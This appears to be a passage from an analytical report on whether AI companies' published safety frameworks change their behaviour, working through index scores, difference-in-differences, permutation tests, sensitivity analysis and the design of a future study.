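Meta published its first framework in early 2025 and updated it on 14 July. On 7 April 2026 it issued a fuller document, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In it, Meta also promised to publish a description of how it intends its models to behave.

A day later, Meta released Muse Spark. Meta's tests had not ruled out that the model, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack, so Meta rated it "high" risk in that area. It then added safeguards and judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower". A framework is supposed to produce this sequence of test, threshold and safeguard. Meta's disclosure had also improved. In the Winter 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute had found much less detail in Meta's model cards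 than in those of the three early adopters.

The one-day interval weakens this evidence. Tests of this kind take weeks, so Meta almost certainly had the results when it finalized the text. Meta hasn't disclosed the test scores that would put a model over its chemical and biological threshold, so outsiders can't check whether it set the level before seeing the results. Meta had also done this kind of testing before it adopted the framework, studying in 2024 whether Llama 3 helped volunteers plan chemical and biological attacks.

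The institute's reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership. The new leaders could have produced both the fuller framework and the more careful launch.

### The calculation with index scores

The institute's Winter 2025 edition used evidence gathered up to 8 November 2025, and its Summer 2026 edition used evidence up to 3 June 2026. Meta's fuller framework falls between those dates, but xAI's first final framework does not, so for xAI, comparing the editions can capture only the effect of the replacement it published on 31 December 2025.

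| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Average of the three non-adopters | 1.04 | 0.74 | −0.30 |

The estimate for Meta is 0.22 − (−0.30), or +0.52, which is about half a letter grade. For xAI it is −0.52 − (−0.30), or −0.22. Averaging the two gives +0.15.

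The five companies started within 0.19 points of each other, so this comparison is fairer than any that includes Anthropic. But one company with a framework ended up above the non-adopters and another ended up below them. The gap between those two is much larger than the average effect. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which don't have frameworks, also moved 0.44 points apart.

The Risk Assessment domain gives the most favourable result for frameworks. Meta rose from 1.18 to a D+, a gain of at least 0.12. The three non-adopters averaged 1.17 in winter and all got an F in summer, so they fell by at least 0.47 on average. The estimate for Meta is therefore at least 0.59. xAI fell to a D−, a loss of at most 0.48, so its estimate is roughly zero or higher.

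Part of this pattern comes from stricter marking. Anthropic and OpenAI also dropped from a B to a C+ in Risk Assessment. Subtraction removes the effect of stricter marking if the change is the same for every company, which is one advantage of the method over comparing scores within a single edition.

### What else changed between the editions

Subtraction does not remove changes that affect some companies more than others, and there were several.

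The institute added two indicators to the Current Harms domain, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. They probably hurt Meta, whose grade in that domain fell from D+ to D− after reviewers cited its record on children's safety and a $375 million jury finding. When letter grades are converted to numbers, the estimates across all six domains are +0.54 for Meta and −0.06 for xAI, compared with +0.52 and −0.22 using the exact scores. Without Current Harms, the letter-grade estimates rise to +0.80 and −0.04. The new indicators therefore seem to have masked some of Meta's improvement.

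The panel also changed. Six reviewers graded both editions, two left, and Robert Trager of Oxford University joined. A new reviewer who marks every company low would not bias the calculation, but one who rates Meta in particular higher than a predecessor did would raise the estimate for Meta. Nobody outside the institute can check whether this happened.

The survey is a bigger problem, because Meta answered it in 2026 but not in 2025, while xAI answered it in 2025 but not in 2026. xAI dropped from C to D in Information Sharing and from D to F in Governance, the two domains that depend most on survey answers. Allowing for rounding, those two drops account for between 0.17 and 0.43 of its overall fall of 0.52, though some of that may reflect a real decline.

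Earlier replies suggest that the score gain from answering the survey varies a lot. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both answered for the Winter 2025 edition after not answering for the previous one. Google DeepMind's score rose by 0.32 and Anthropic's by only 0.03. Meta's gain of 0.22 falls within that range, so answering the survey might explain all of it, although Meta's fuller framework and more extensive testing presumably counted too.

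The choice of starting edition matters even more. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek scores of 1.06, 1.23, 0.62 and 0.37, and left out Alibaba. The table compares Meta and xAI with the average of Z.ai and DeepSeek over three periods.

| Period | Change in Z.ai and DeepSeek | Estimate for Meta | Estimate for xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 to Winter 2025 | +0.58 | −0.54 | −0.64 |
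| Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 | −0.40 | +0.62 | −0.13 |
| Summer 2025 to Summer 2026 | +0.18 | +0.08 | −0.76 |

Over the full year, Meta gained 0.26 points, and so did Z.ai, which has no framework. Almost all of the apparent effect of Meta's framework comes from starting the comparison when the Chinese companies' scores were unusually high.

In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a new explanation of Chinese regulation in every domain so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies by American habits. This change, which had nothing to do with safety practice, probably helped cause the jump in Z.ai's and DeepSeek's scores. It makes the first row of the table nearly useless, and that is the only row that isolates xAI's move from a draft to a final framework. The "before" score in that row also omits Grok 4, the release it most needs to cover, because the institute finished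 scoring the earlier edition before Grok 4 came out.

The non-adopters' scores rose by more than half a point in one period, then lost most of that gain in the next. Analysts usually check the parallel trends assumption by seeing whether the two groups' scores moved together before adoption. These scores are too unstable to pass that check.

### The Seoul deadline as an outside push

A better design would use an adoption date that the company did not choose. The Seoul commitments come close to this. The signatories promised frameworks by the next summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025, a date that did not depend on whether the companies were ready. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published that month, and xAI dated its draft 10 February, the day the summit opened. It is hard to believe that so many companies would have finished in the same month without the deadline.

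| Group | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed, with a framework by the Seoul summit in May 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Signed and published after the Seoul summit | Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Signed and had not published by December 2025 | Z.ai, Mistral, MiniMax, 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Never signed | Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, StepFun |

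The rows for companies that published a framework follow the list in METR's comparison. Seventeen of the twenty signatories had no framework at the time of the Seoul summit, and nine of those seventeen had published one by the end of 2025.

If signing pushed companies to publish and did nothing else, the analyst could work out the effect of publishing from the gap between signers and non-signers. Only some signers published, so those companies must account for the whole gap:

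**effect of publishing = gap between signers and non-signers ÷ difference in the share that published**

Meta, xAI, Z.ai and Mistral, all in the Summer 2026 index, signed without having a framework. They average 0.795, which is 0.125 higher than the 0.67 average for Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed. Two of the four signers published a framework and neither of the others did, so the estimated effect of publishing is 0.125 ÷ 0.5, or 0.25 points. That is less than a quarter of the raw gap of 1.15.

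The calculation compares companies by whether they signed rather than whether they published, but signing was also a choice. Governments invited companies to join, and the companies decided whether to accept. A company that already meant to write a framework gave up nothing by promising one. A Chinese developer had to weigh how a pledge to the British and South Korean governments would look at home, and DeepSeek and Alibaba instead signed the Chinese commitments that the state institute CAICT organised. The twenty companies that signed could also choose whether to keep the promise, since missing the deadline carried no penalty.

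Signing might also change a developer's conduct in ways that don't depend on publishing a framework. Part of the 0.125 would then come from the promise itself, and 0.25 would overstate the effect of publishing a framework.

The 10 February 2025 deadline for publishing frameworks is more useful than the list of companies that signed. Microsoft's and Amazon's cultures didn't change that day, so a sudden improvement in their releases that spring, relative to those of companies whose frameworks were already a year old, would be hard to explain by selection. Testing this would require scoring the last major model before the deadline and the first one after it from each company that published a framework that February. The Future of Life Institute's index can't be used for this because it doesn't cover Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere or G42.

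### Loosened pledges as a reverse test

If adopting a framework makes a company more careful, weakening one should make it less careful. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally in February 2026, and the institute's reviewers said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had loosened their frameworks too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

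OpenAI loosened its commitments much earlier than Anthropic. The version of its framework that reviewers criticised dates from April 2025 and lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a risky model without similar protections. That version was therefore in force during both editions of the index, which makes OpenAI a natural comparison for the others.

| Company | Version with the looser pledge | Change in overall score | Risk Assessment grade |
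|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2026 | −0.01 | B to C+ |
| Google DeepMind | By April 2026 | −0.07 | C+ to C+ |
| Meta | Probably April 2026 | +0.22 | D to D+ |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | −0.03 | B to C+ |

The overall scores of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI barely moved. In Risk Assessment, Anthropic's score fell by 0.5 to 0.9 points, and the score of OpenAI, whose pledge had not changed, fell by 0.3 to 0.7. These ranges overlap, so Anthropic's score may have fallen no more than OpenAI's.

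Some of the slippage at Anthropic came before the new policy. In Winter 2025 the institute noted that Anthropic's latest round of testing did not include a trial of how much its models help people do harm. Perhaps the new policy reflected what Anthropic was already doing, in which case the revision was a result of declining caution rather than a cause.

Anthropic's conduct was not uniformly looser after the revision either. In April 2026, two months after dropping the pledge, it limited access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities, instead of releasing it generally. This was a decision about deployment, though, and the pledge covered development. A promise to pause affects conduct only when a company reaches the condition it names. A company may keep the promise without ever coming near that condition, or drop it and still pause for other reasons.

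The test has little power to detect a change so soon. The institute stopped gathering evidence about fourteen weeks after Anthropic's revision and seven weeks after Google DeepMind's latest version. A company is unlikely to have dismissed its testing team or switched off working classifiers in that time. If frameworks create jobs and routines, these can outlast the wording that created them, and conduct might decline only after several more models, when budgets come up for review.

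Companies also changed several things at once. Anthropic's new policy requires it to publish risk reports every three to six months, and Meta's April document seems to have weakened its pledge to pause while expanding its list of risks. Meta's gain of 0.22 therefore combines the effects of strengthening some parts of its framework and weakening others. Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B− in the same edition in which reviewers criticised its retreat.

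### When frameworks affect companies without them

Difference-in-differences treats non-adopters as a record of what would have happened without frameworks. If one company's framework changes what another company does, the record is contaminated. This is spillover, and its effect on the calculation is simple:

**estimated effect = true effect on adopters − spillover to non-adopters**

Suppose general progress raises every company's score by 5 points, a framework adds 10 for its own company, and non-adopters gain 4 by copying it. Adopters rise by 15 and non-adopters by 9, so the estimated effect is 6, even though frameworks added 10 points for each adopter and 4 for each non-adopter. If non-adopters had instead exploited their rivals' caution by rushing out models, and lost 3 points as a result, the estimate would be 13, and this harmful side effect would make frameworks look better.

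xAI's framework of 31 December 2025 cites best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded (xAI, 2025). Advice from the early adopters thus shaped a later adopter's document. Safety practices could also spread to companies that publish nothing, through the same advice, employees who change jobs, and customers who start asking every supplier for test results.

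Weakened commitments can also spread from one company to another. One reviewer for the institute judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates only partly support this. The versions of Meta's and Google DeepMind's frameworks that reviewers criticised appeared about two months after Anthropic's retreat, but OpenAI had made its requirements depend on competitors ten months before it. All four companies faced the same competition, which could have led each to loosen its pledge without copying the others.

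An analyst can look for spillover by comparing non-adopters that differ in their exposure to the adopters. If there is spillover, a developer that sells to the same business customers as Anthropic, or hires from it, should improve faster than one that sells mainly to Chinese consumers. If it does, the less exposed developer is the better comparison for the adopters, even though it resembles them less.

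### The end of the voluntary period

Spillover threatened to blur the difference between developers with and without safety frameworks, and the law has now done so. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code of practice, and xAI has signed its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, but the law still covers it. California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework since January 2026.

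Companies therefore worked under a framework with no such legal duty for only a short time. Between first publishing a framework and August 2025, Anthropic had about 22 months, OpenAI 19, Google DeepMind 14 and Meta about six. xAI had none, because it published its final framework on 20 August, after the EU duties had begun. Only the record before August 2025 is not confounded by those duties, and the index had barely started by then.

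The timing of xAI's later documents also fits the dates of legal requirements. xAI published its new framework the day before the California law took effect, and its June 2026 revision used terminology from the EU code (xAI, 2026).

California's law also complicates the comparison for Meta and xAI, because it took effect between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions and applies to both of them but not to Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Comparing the two groups over those months therefore can't separate the effect of frameworks from the effect of the law. The law alone doesn't explain the results, since it covered Meta and xAI equally and their scores moved in opposite directions.

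Once the law requires every large American developer to publish a framework, analysts can no longer compare those that have one with those that don't. Companies still choose how much to promise beyond the legal minimum. Anthropic, for example, keeps its detailed commitments in a policy that the law doesn't cover. From 2026 onwards, analysts can date changes in these extra commitments and compare companies that add to them with companies that cut them.

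## Testing how far a result from so few companies holds

In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, developers with frameworks lead those without by 1.15 points, but the groups contain only five and four companies. Luck could produce part of that gap, and so could selection. A permutation test measures how easily luck could produce a gap that large, and a sensitivity analysis estimates how strong selection would have to be to explain it.

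### Why 857 releases are closer to nine observations

Counting releases instead of companies makes the sample much larger, but releases by the same company are not independent. SemiAnalysis found 857 releases by nine Chinese developers, and a similar record for American companies would add hundreds more. A company adopts a framework once, for all its models, and much the same people decide how to test each one and what to publish. If a developer published no safety results for its last ten models, it will probably publish none for the eleventh, so that release adds little information.

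Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, give a formula for how much the uncertainty (strictly, the variance) of an estimate grows when observations come in clusters of equal size:

**1 + (M − 1) × ρ**

Here *M* is the number of observations in each cluster, and *ρ* is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always alike. Dividing the number of releases by this factor gives the number of unrelated releases that would be equally informative. For 857 releases by nine companies, *M* is about 95.

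| Correlation between releases by one company (ρ) | Factor | Equivalent number of unrelated releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 857 |
| 0.05 | 5.7 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 10.4 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 48.1 | 18 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 9 |

Nobody has measured *ρ* for safety practice, but a value near zero is hard to believe given companies' habits. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 cuts the effective sample to a tenth of its apparent size. SemiAnalysis's nine developers also all lack frameworks, so adding their releases would enlarge only the group without them.

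MacKinnon and colleagues advise analysts never to use clusters smaller than the units that receive the treatment. Companies adopt frameworks, so the company is the smallest unit an analyst should treat as independent. MacKinnon and colleagues add that larger clusters may be safer when the smaller ones influence each other, and AI developers in one country hire from each other and obey the same laws. Grouping the nine companies in the index by country would leave three observations: the United States, China and France. There are three ways to pick one country as the adopter, so even a perfect result would have a one in three chance of occurring by luck.

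### The permutation test

The standard formulas tend to make margins of error too small when there are few clusters, which here are the nine companies. A permutation test avoids those formulas. It starts by assuming that frameworks have no effect on the scores and that chance decided which companies adopted one. Each company's score would then be the same whether or not it adopted a framework, and any five of the nine could have been the adopters.

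There are 126 ways to label five of the nine companies as adopters. The analyst computes the gap for each labelling and counts how many gaps are at least as large as the real one. Every labelling with a gap close to the real one has Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as adopters, so only the fifth company varies.

| Fifth company labelled an adopter | Gap |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | 1.25 |
| Alibaba | 1.25 |
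| xAI (the real grouping) | 1.15 |
| DeepSeek | 1.07 |

Three of the 126 labellings produce a gap in the adopters' favour at least as large as the real one, so *p* = 3 ÷ 126, or 0.024. If the labels were assigned at random, a gap this large would appear about once in 42 tries. Three more labellings put the non-adopters ahead by at least as much. An analyst with no prior view about which group would do better should count those too, which gives *p* = 0.048.

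Such tests can be useful even with small numbers. Hagemann (2018), in *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small*, developed a related test for data with many observations in each of a few clusters, and reports that it performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated clusters.

But the result depends heavily on the early adopters. Removing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind leaves two late adopters, Meta and xAI, to compare with the four non-adopters. There are 15 ways to choose two companies from six, and three of them give a gap at least as large as the actual 0.35. That makes *p* 0.20, so luck could easily explain the late adopters' lead. But with only 15 possible pairs, the lowest possible *p* is 1 ÷ 15, or 0.067, which would miss the customary cutoff of 0.05 even if Meta and xAI had outscored every non-adopter. The test therefore can't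 show that their frameworks had no effect.

The result also depends on the outcome used. If the analyst removes the framework grades and converts the other letter grades to numbers, three of the 126 labellings still produce a gap at least as large as the real one. With Current Harms alone, the domain that relies least on what companies say about themselves, 31 do, and *p* rises to about 0.25.

#### A low p-value with no effect at all

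The permutation test does not account for selection. In one version of the ten-company example, all five safety-minded companies adopt frameworks and none of the others do. Even if frameworks had no effect, the adopters would still test 80% of their releases and the non-adopters 20%, because that is how the two kinds of company behave. Of the 252 ways to choose five companies from ten, only the actual set of adopters gives a gap that large, so *p* would be 0.004, a stronger result than the index produces.

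The low *p* is correct, since those labels were not assigned at random, but nobody thought they were. For the same reason, a *p* of 0.024 for the index doesn't mean there is a 2.4% chance that frameworks have no effect.

More elaborate tests relax the assumption of random assignment. *Randomization Inference* (2024) covers settings with few clusters where the assumption holds only approximately and the approximation improves as the sample grows. But collecting more releases from Anthropic would not make its decision to write a safety framework any more random.

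### How strong selection would have to be

Medical researchers faced a similar problem with smoking. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, but some unmeasured trait might have made people both smoke and fall ill. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Jerome Cornfield and colleagues asked in 1959 how strong such a trait would have to be to explain the whole association.

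Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, turned that question into a general formula. It uses two ratios. The first, *a*, is how many times as common the hidden trait is among adopters as among non-adopters. The second, *b*, is how many times as likely the outcome is for companies with the trait as for companies without it, comparing adopters with adopters and non-adopters with non-adopters and taking the larger result. Together they give the bias factor:

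**bias factor = a × b ÷ (a + b − 1)**

Dividing the observed ratio between the groups by this factor gives the lowest value the true ratio could have.

In the original ten-company example, adopters test 78% of their releases and non-adopters test 32%, a ratio of 2.44. Safety-minded companies make up four fifths of the adopters and one fifth of the non-adopters, so *a* is 4. Without a framework, safety-minded companies test 80% of releases and the others test 20%, so *b* is also 4. With a framework, the figures are 90% and 30%, which gives a smaller ratio. The bias factor is 16 ÷ 7, or 2.29, and dividing 2.44 by 2.29 gives 1.07. So even if culture distorted the comparison as much as *a* and *b* allow, frameworks would still raise the testing rate by at least 7% in relative terms.

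If all ten companies had frameworks, they would test 60% of their releases on average, and if none did, they would test 50%. The true effect is therefore a ratio of 1.2, which is larger than the formula's result because the formula gives the worst case across all hidden traits with those two ratios.

An analyst who doesn't know *a* and *b* can try a range of values.

| a | b | Bias factor | Lowest possible true ratio, if 2.44 is observed |
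|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.82 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.80 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.29 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 0.88 |

A trait that is only twice as common among adopters can't explain a ratio of 2.44, even if it makes testing ten times as likely. In the last row the ratio falls below 1, so selection could account for everything. If the two ratios are equal, the point at which that becomes possible is

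**R + √(R × (R − 1))**

where *R* is the observed ratio. For 2.44 this gives 4.3. Selection that was only slightly stronger than in the example could therefore have produced the whole gap. For the smoking ratio of 9, the same formula gives 17.5, and it is much harder to think of a trait that is 17.5 times as common among smokers and also makes lung cancer 17.5 times as likely.

#### Why real companies are harder to defend

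For the early adopters, *a* may have no upper limit. In 2023 all three published research on extreme risks, and none of the other six companies in the index did. If publishing such research marks a safety-minded company, all three early adopters were safety-minded and none of the others were. As *a* grows without limit, the bias factor approaches *b*, so bias could explain a ratio of 2.44 if safety-minded companies tested 2.44 times as much as the others of their own accord. Research papers are an imperfect sign of culture, so the real value of *a* is probably finite, but nothing in the public record shows that it is small.

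The method also suits shares better than index scores. Ding and VanderWeele extend it from probabilities to any outcome that can't be negative, which would include the index scores. The five adopters average 1.78 and the non-adopters 0.64, a ratio of 2.80, and selection would need ratios of about 5.0 to explain that. If the institute had numbered the same grades from 1 to 5 instead of from 0 to 4, the ratio would be 1.70, and selection would need ratios of only 2.8. An analyst should therefore apply the formula to shares, such as the share of releases with published biology tests at launch, where zero means none.

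Ding and VanderWeele's formula corrects only for hidden traits. If adopters publish more of the tests they run, the observed ratio will be too high, and the formula won't correct it. Chance also needs separate treatment. In one of their examples, the observed ratio is 2.1, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 3.1. Dividing by a bias factor of 1.75 lowers the ratio to 1.20 and the bottom of the range to 0.8, so hidden traits of that strength could explain the result when combined with chance, though not alone.

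### A checklist for published comparisons

Six questions catch most of the ways a comparison between adopters and non-adopters can go wrong.

| Question | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|
| Did the analyst decide who counts as an adopter before seeing the outcomes? | Choosing the rule that gives the preferred answer |
| Did the analyst count releases the same way on both sides? | Counting every variant in one group and only flagships in the other |
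| Does the outcome leave out grades for the framework itself? | Giving adopters credit for being adopters |
| Are the models equally capable? | Mistaking weaker models for careless developers |
| Does the study report a practice that frameworks don't cover? | Crediting frameworks with what culture would have done anyway |
| Does the result survive leaving out each company in turn? | Relying on one unusual company |

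The first fault is the easiest to commit by accident, because each rule for sorting companies is defensible. The rules give very different results on the index scores.

| Rule | Adopters | Possible labellings | Labellings with a gap at least as large | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 7 | 36 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Publication | 5 | 126 | 3 | 0.024 |
| Strict | 3 | 84 | 1 | 0.012 |

An analyst who tried all three rules and reported only the last would get a result that looks twice as strong as the one under the publication rule. Someone who wanted to show that frameworks don't matter could report only the first. Neither would have to falsify anything, and a reader couldn't detect the selection from the published numbers. The analyst should therefore publish the rule and the reasons for it before collecting the outcomes, or report the results under every rule.

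For the last question, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend recalculating the estimate leaving out one cluster at a time and reporting all the results. The table shows these results for the index.

| Company left out | Gap | p |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.93 | 0.043 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 0.043 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.09 | 0.043 |
| Meta | 1.26 | 0.043 |
| xAI | 1.43 | 0.014 |
| Z.ai | 1.23 | 0.036 |
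| Alibaba | 1.22 | 0.036 |
| DeepSeek | 1.09 | 0.054 |
| Mistral | 1.04 | 0.054 |

The gap stays above 0.9 when any single company is removed. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted early and have similar histories, so removing one leaves two others much like it. Removing all three cut the gap to 0.35, so the analyst should also leave out groups of similar companies. This check can't be done in a study with only one adopter, because removing that company leaves no adopters to compare. MacKinnon and colleagues say that estimates based on one adopter should probably not be believed, which is a good reason to distrust any conclusion about frameworks that rests on xAI's record alone.

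Some of these faults are easier to repair than others. Anyone with the domain grades can remove those for frameworks in a few minutes. Matching models by ability requires new data, and adding a missing negative control may be impossible if nobody recorded the practice at the time.

### The best study still possible

The voluntary period is over, but its documents survive. Researchers could use them to build a record of every major release from 2022 to 2025 and have people grade each entry without knowing which company made the model.

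The record would have one entry for each model family, dated from its public release. Each entry would give the model's ability, whether its weights were open, and which framework and laws were in force. It would also list the safety results available at launch and those that came later. Starting in 2022 would provide a baseline from before any company had a framework. Entries after August 2025 would need a flag because the EU's duties had begun by then.

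The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) already lists the biological tests that developers ran on particular models, such as whether a model could help someone get round the screening of DNA orders. For some tests, it also notes how the testers set up the model, what human experts scored on the same task, and what result would have ruled a danger in or out. Researchers would still have to add similar entries for older models and for companies that the institute doesn't cover.

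To hide the companies' identities, an editor who does no grading would have to remove their names and replace each company's jargon with plain descriptions. A mention of ASL-4 in a system card, for example, identifies Anthropic. Two graders would then score each entry separately and guess which company it came from. If they guessed right far more often than chance, reputation could still have influenced the scores.

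#### What it could detect

The analysis would apply difference-in-differences to the scores and treat each company as one observation. The number of companies then limits how small an effect the study could find. A standard approximation for the smallest effect that a study would detect four times out of five is

**2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)**

where *n₁* and *n₀* are the numbers of adopters and non-adopters, and *s* is the typical difference (the standard deviation) between one company's change and another's. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and *s* is 15 points.

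| Adopters | Non-adopters | Smallest effect the study would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 28 points |
| 12 | 10 | 18 points |
| 36 | 36 | 10 points |

The middle row has about as many companies as the industry can supply. METR listed twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025, and SemiAnalysis's nine developers plus Mistral make ten without. Some of the twelve may have had too few major releases before their frameworks to be useful, so even 18 points is optimistic. If frameworks raised scores by 10 points, as in the ten-company example, the comparison would miss the effect about two times in three. Grading more releases from each company would reduce *s* somewhat, but not the part of it that comes from companies changing at different speeds.

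The study could therefore detect a large effect, such as companies going from publishing almost no biology tests to publishing them with nearly every flagship model. It could also check whether any change followed the February 2025 deadline. If it detected no effect, frameworks might still have a moderate one.

#### What only internal records could show

Even a perfect version of this record would contain only what companies chose to make public. Arab48 notes that DeepSeek describes safety evaluations and adversarial tests in a general document about its models, without linking results to a particular release. A grader could not give credit for those tests, though DeepSeek may well have run them.

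Public evidence about outside testing has the same weakness. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI had the final say over which parts of testers' reports went into its system cards. The institute also recorded outside tests that finished after staff were already using the model widely. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, and often have to share a single connection with capped usage. In a public record, a rushed test and a thorough one might both appear as "tested by outsiders".

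An auditor with access to the companies' internal records could use test logs to find what developers ran and never published, and launch schedules to find which releases slipped and why. Minutes of release meetings might record whether anyone cited the framework when arguing for a delay. The dates on test plans would be especially useful. If Anthropic had scheduled a round of biology tests before it began drafting its September 2023 policy, the policy could not have caused them. If the plans and budget appeared only after drafting started, the policy would be a much more likely cause, although the auditor would still have to ask whether Anthropic would have commissioned the tests anyway.
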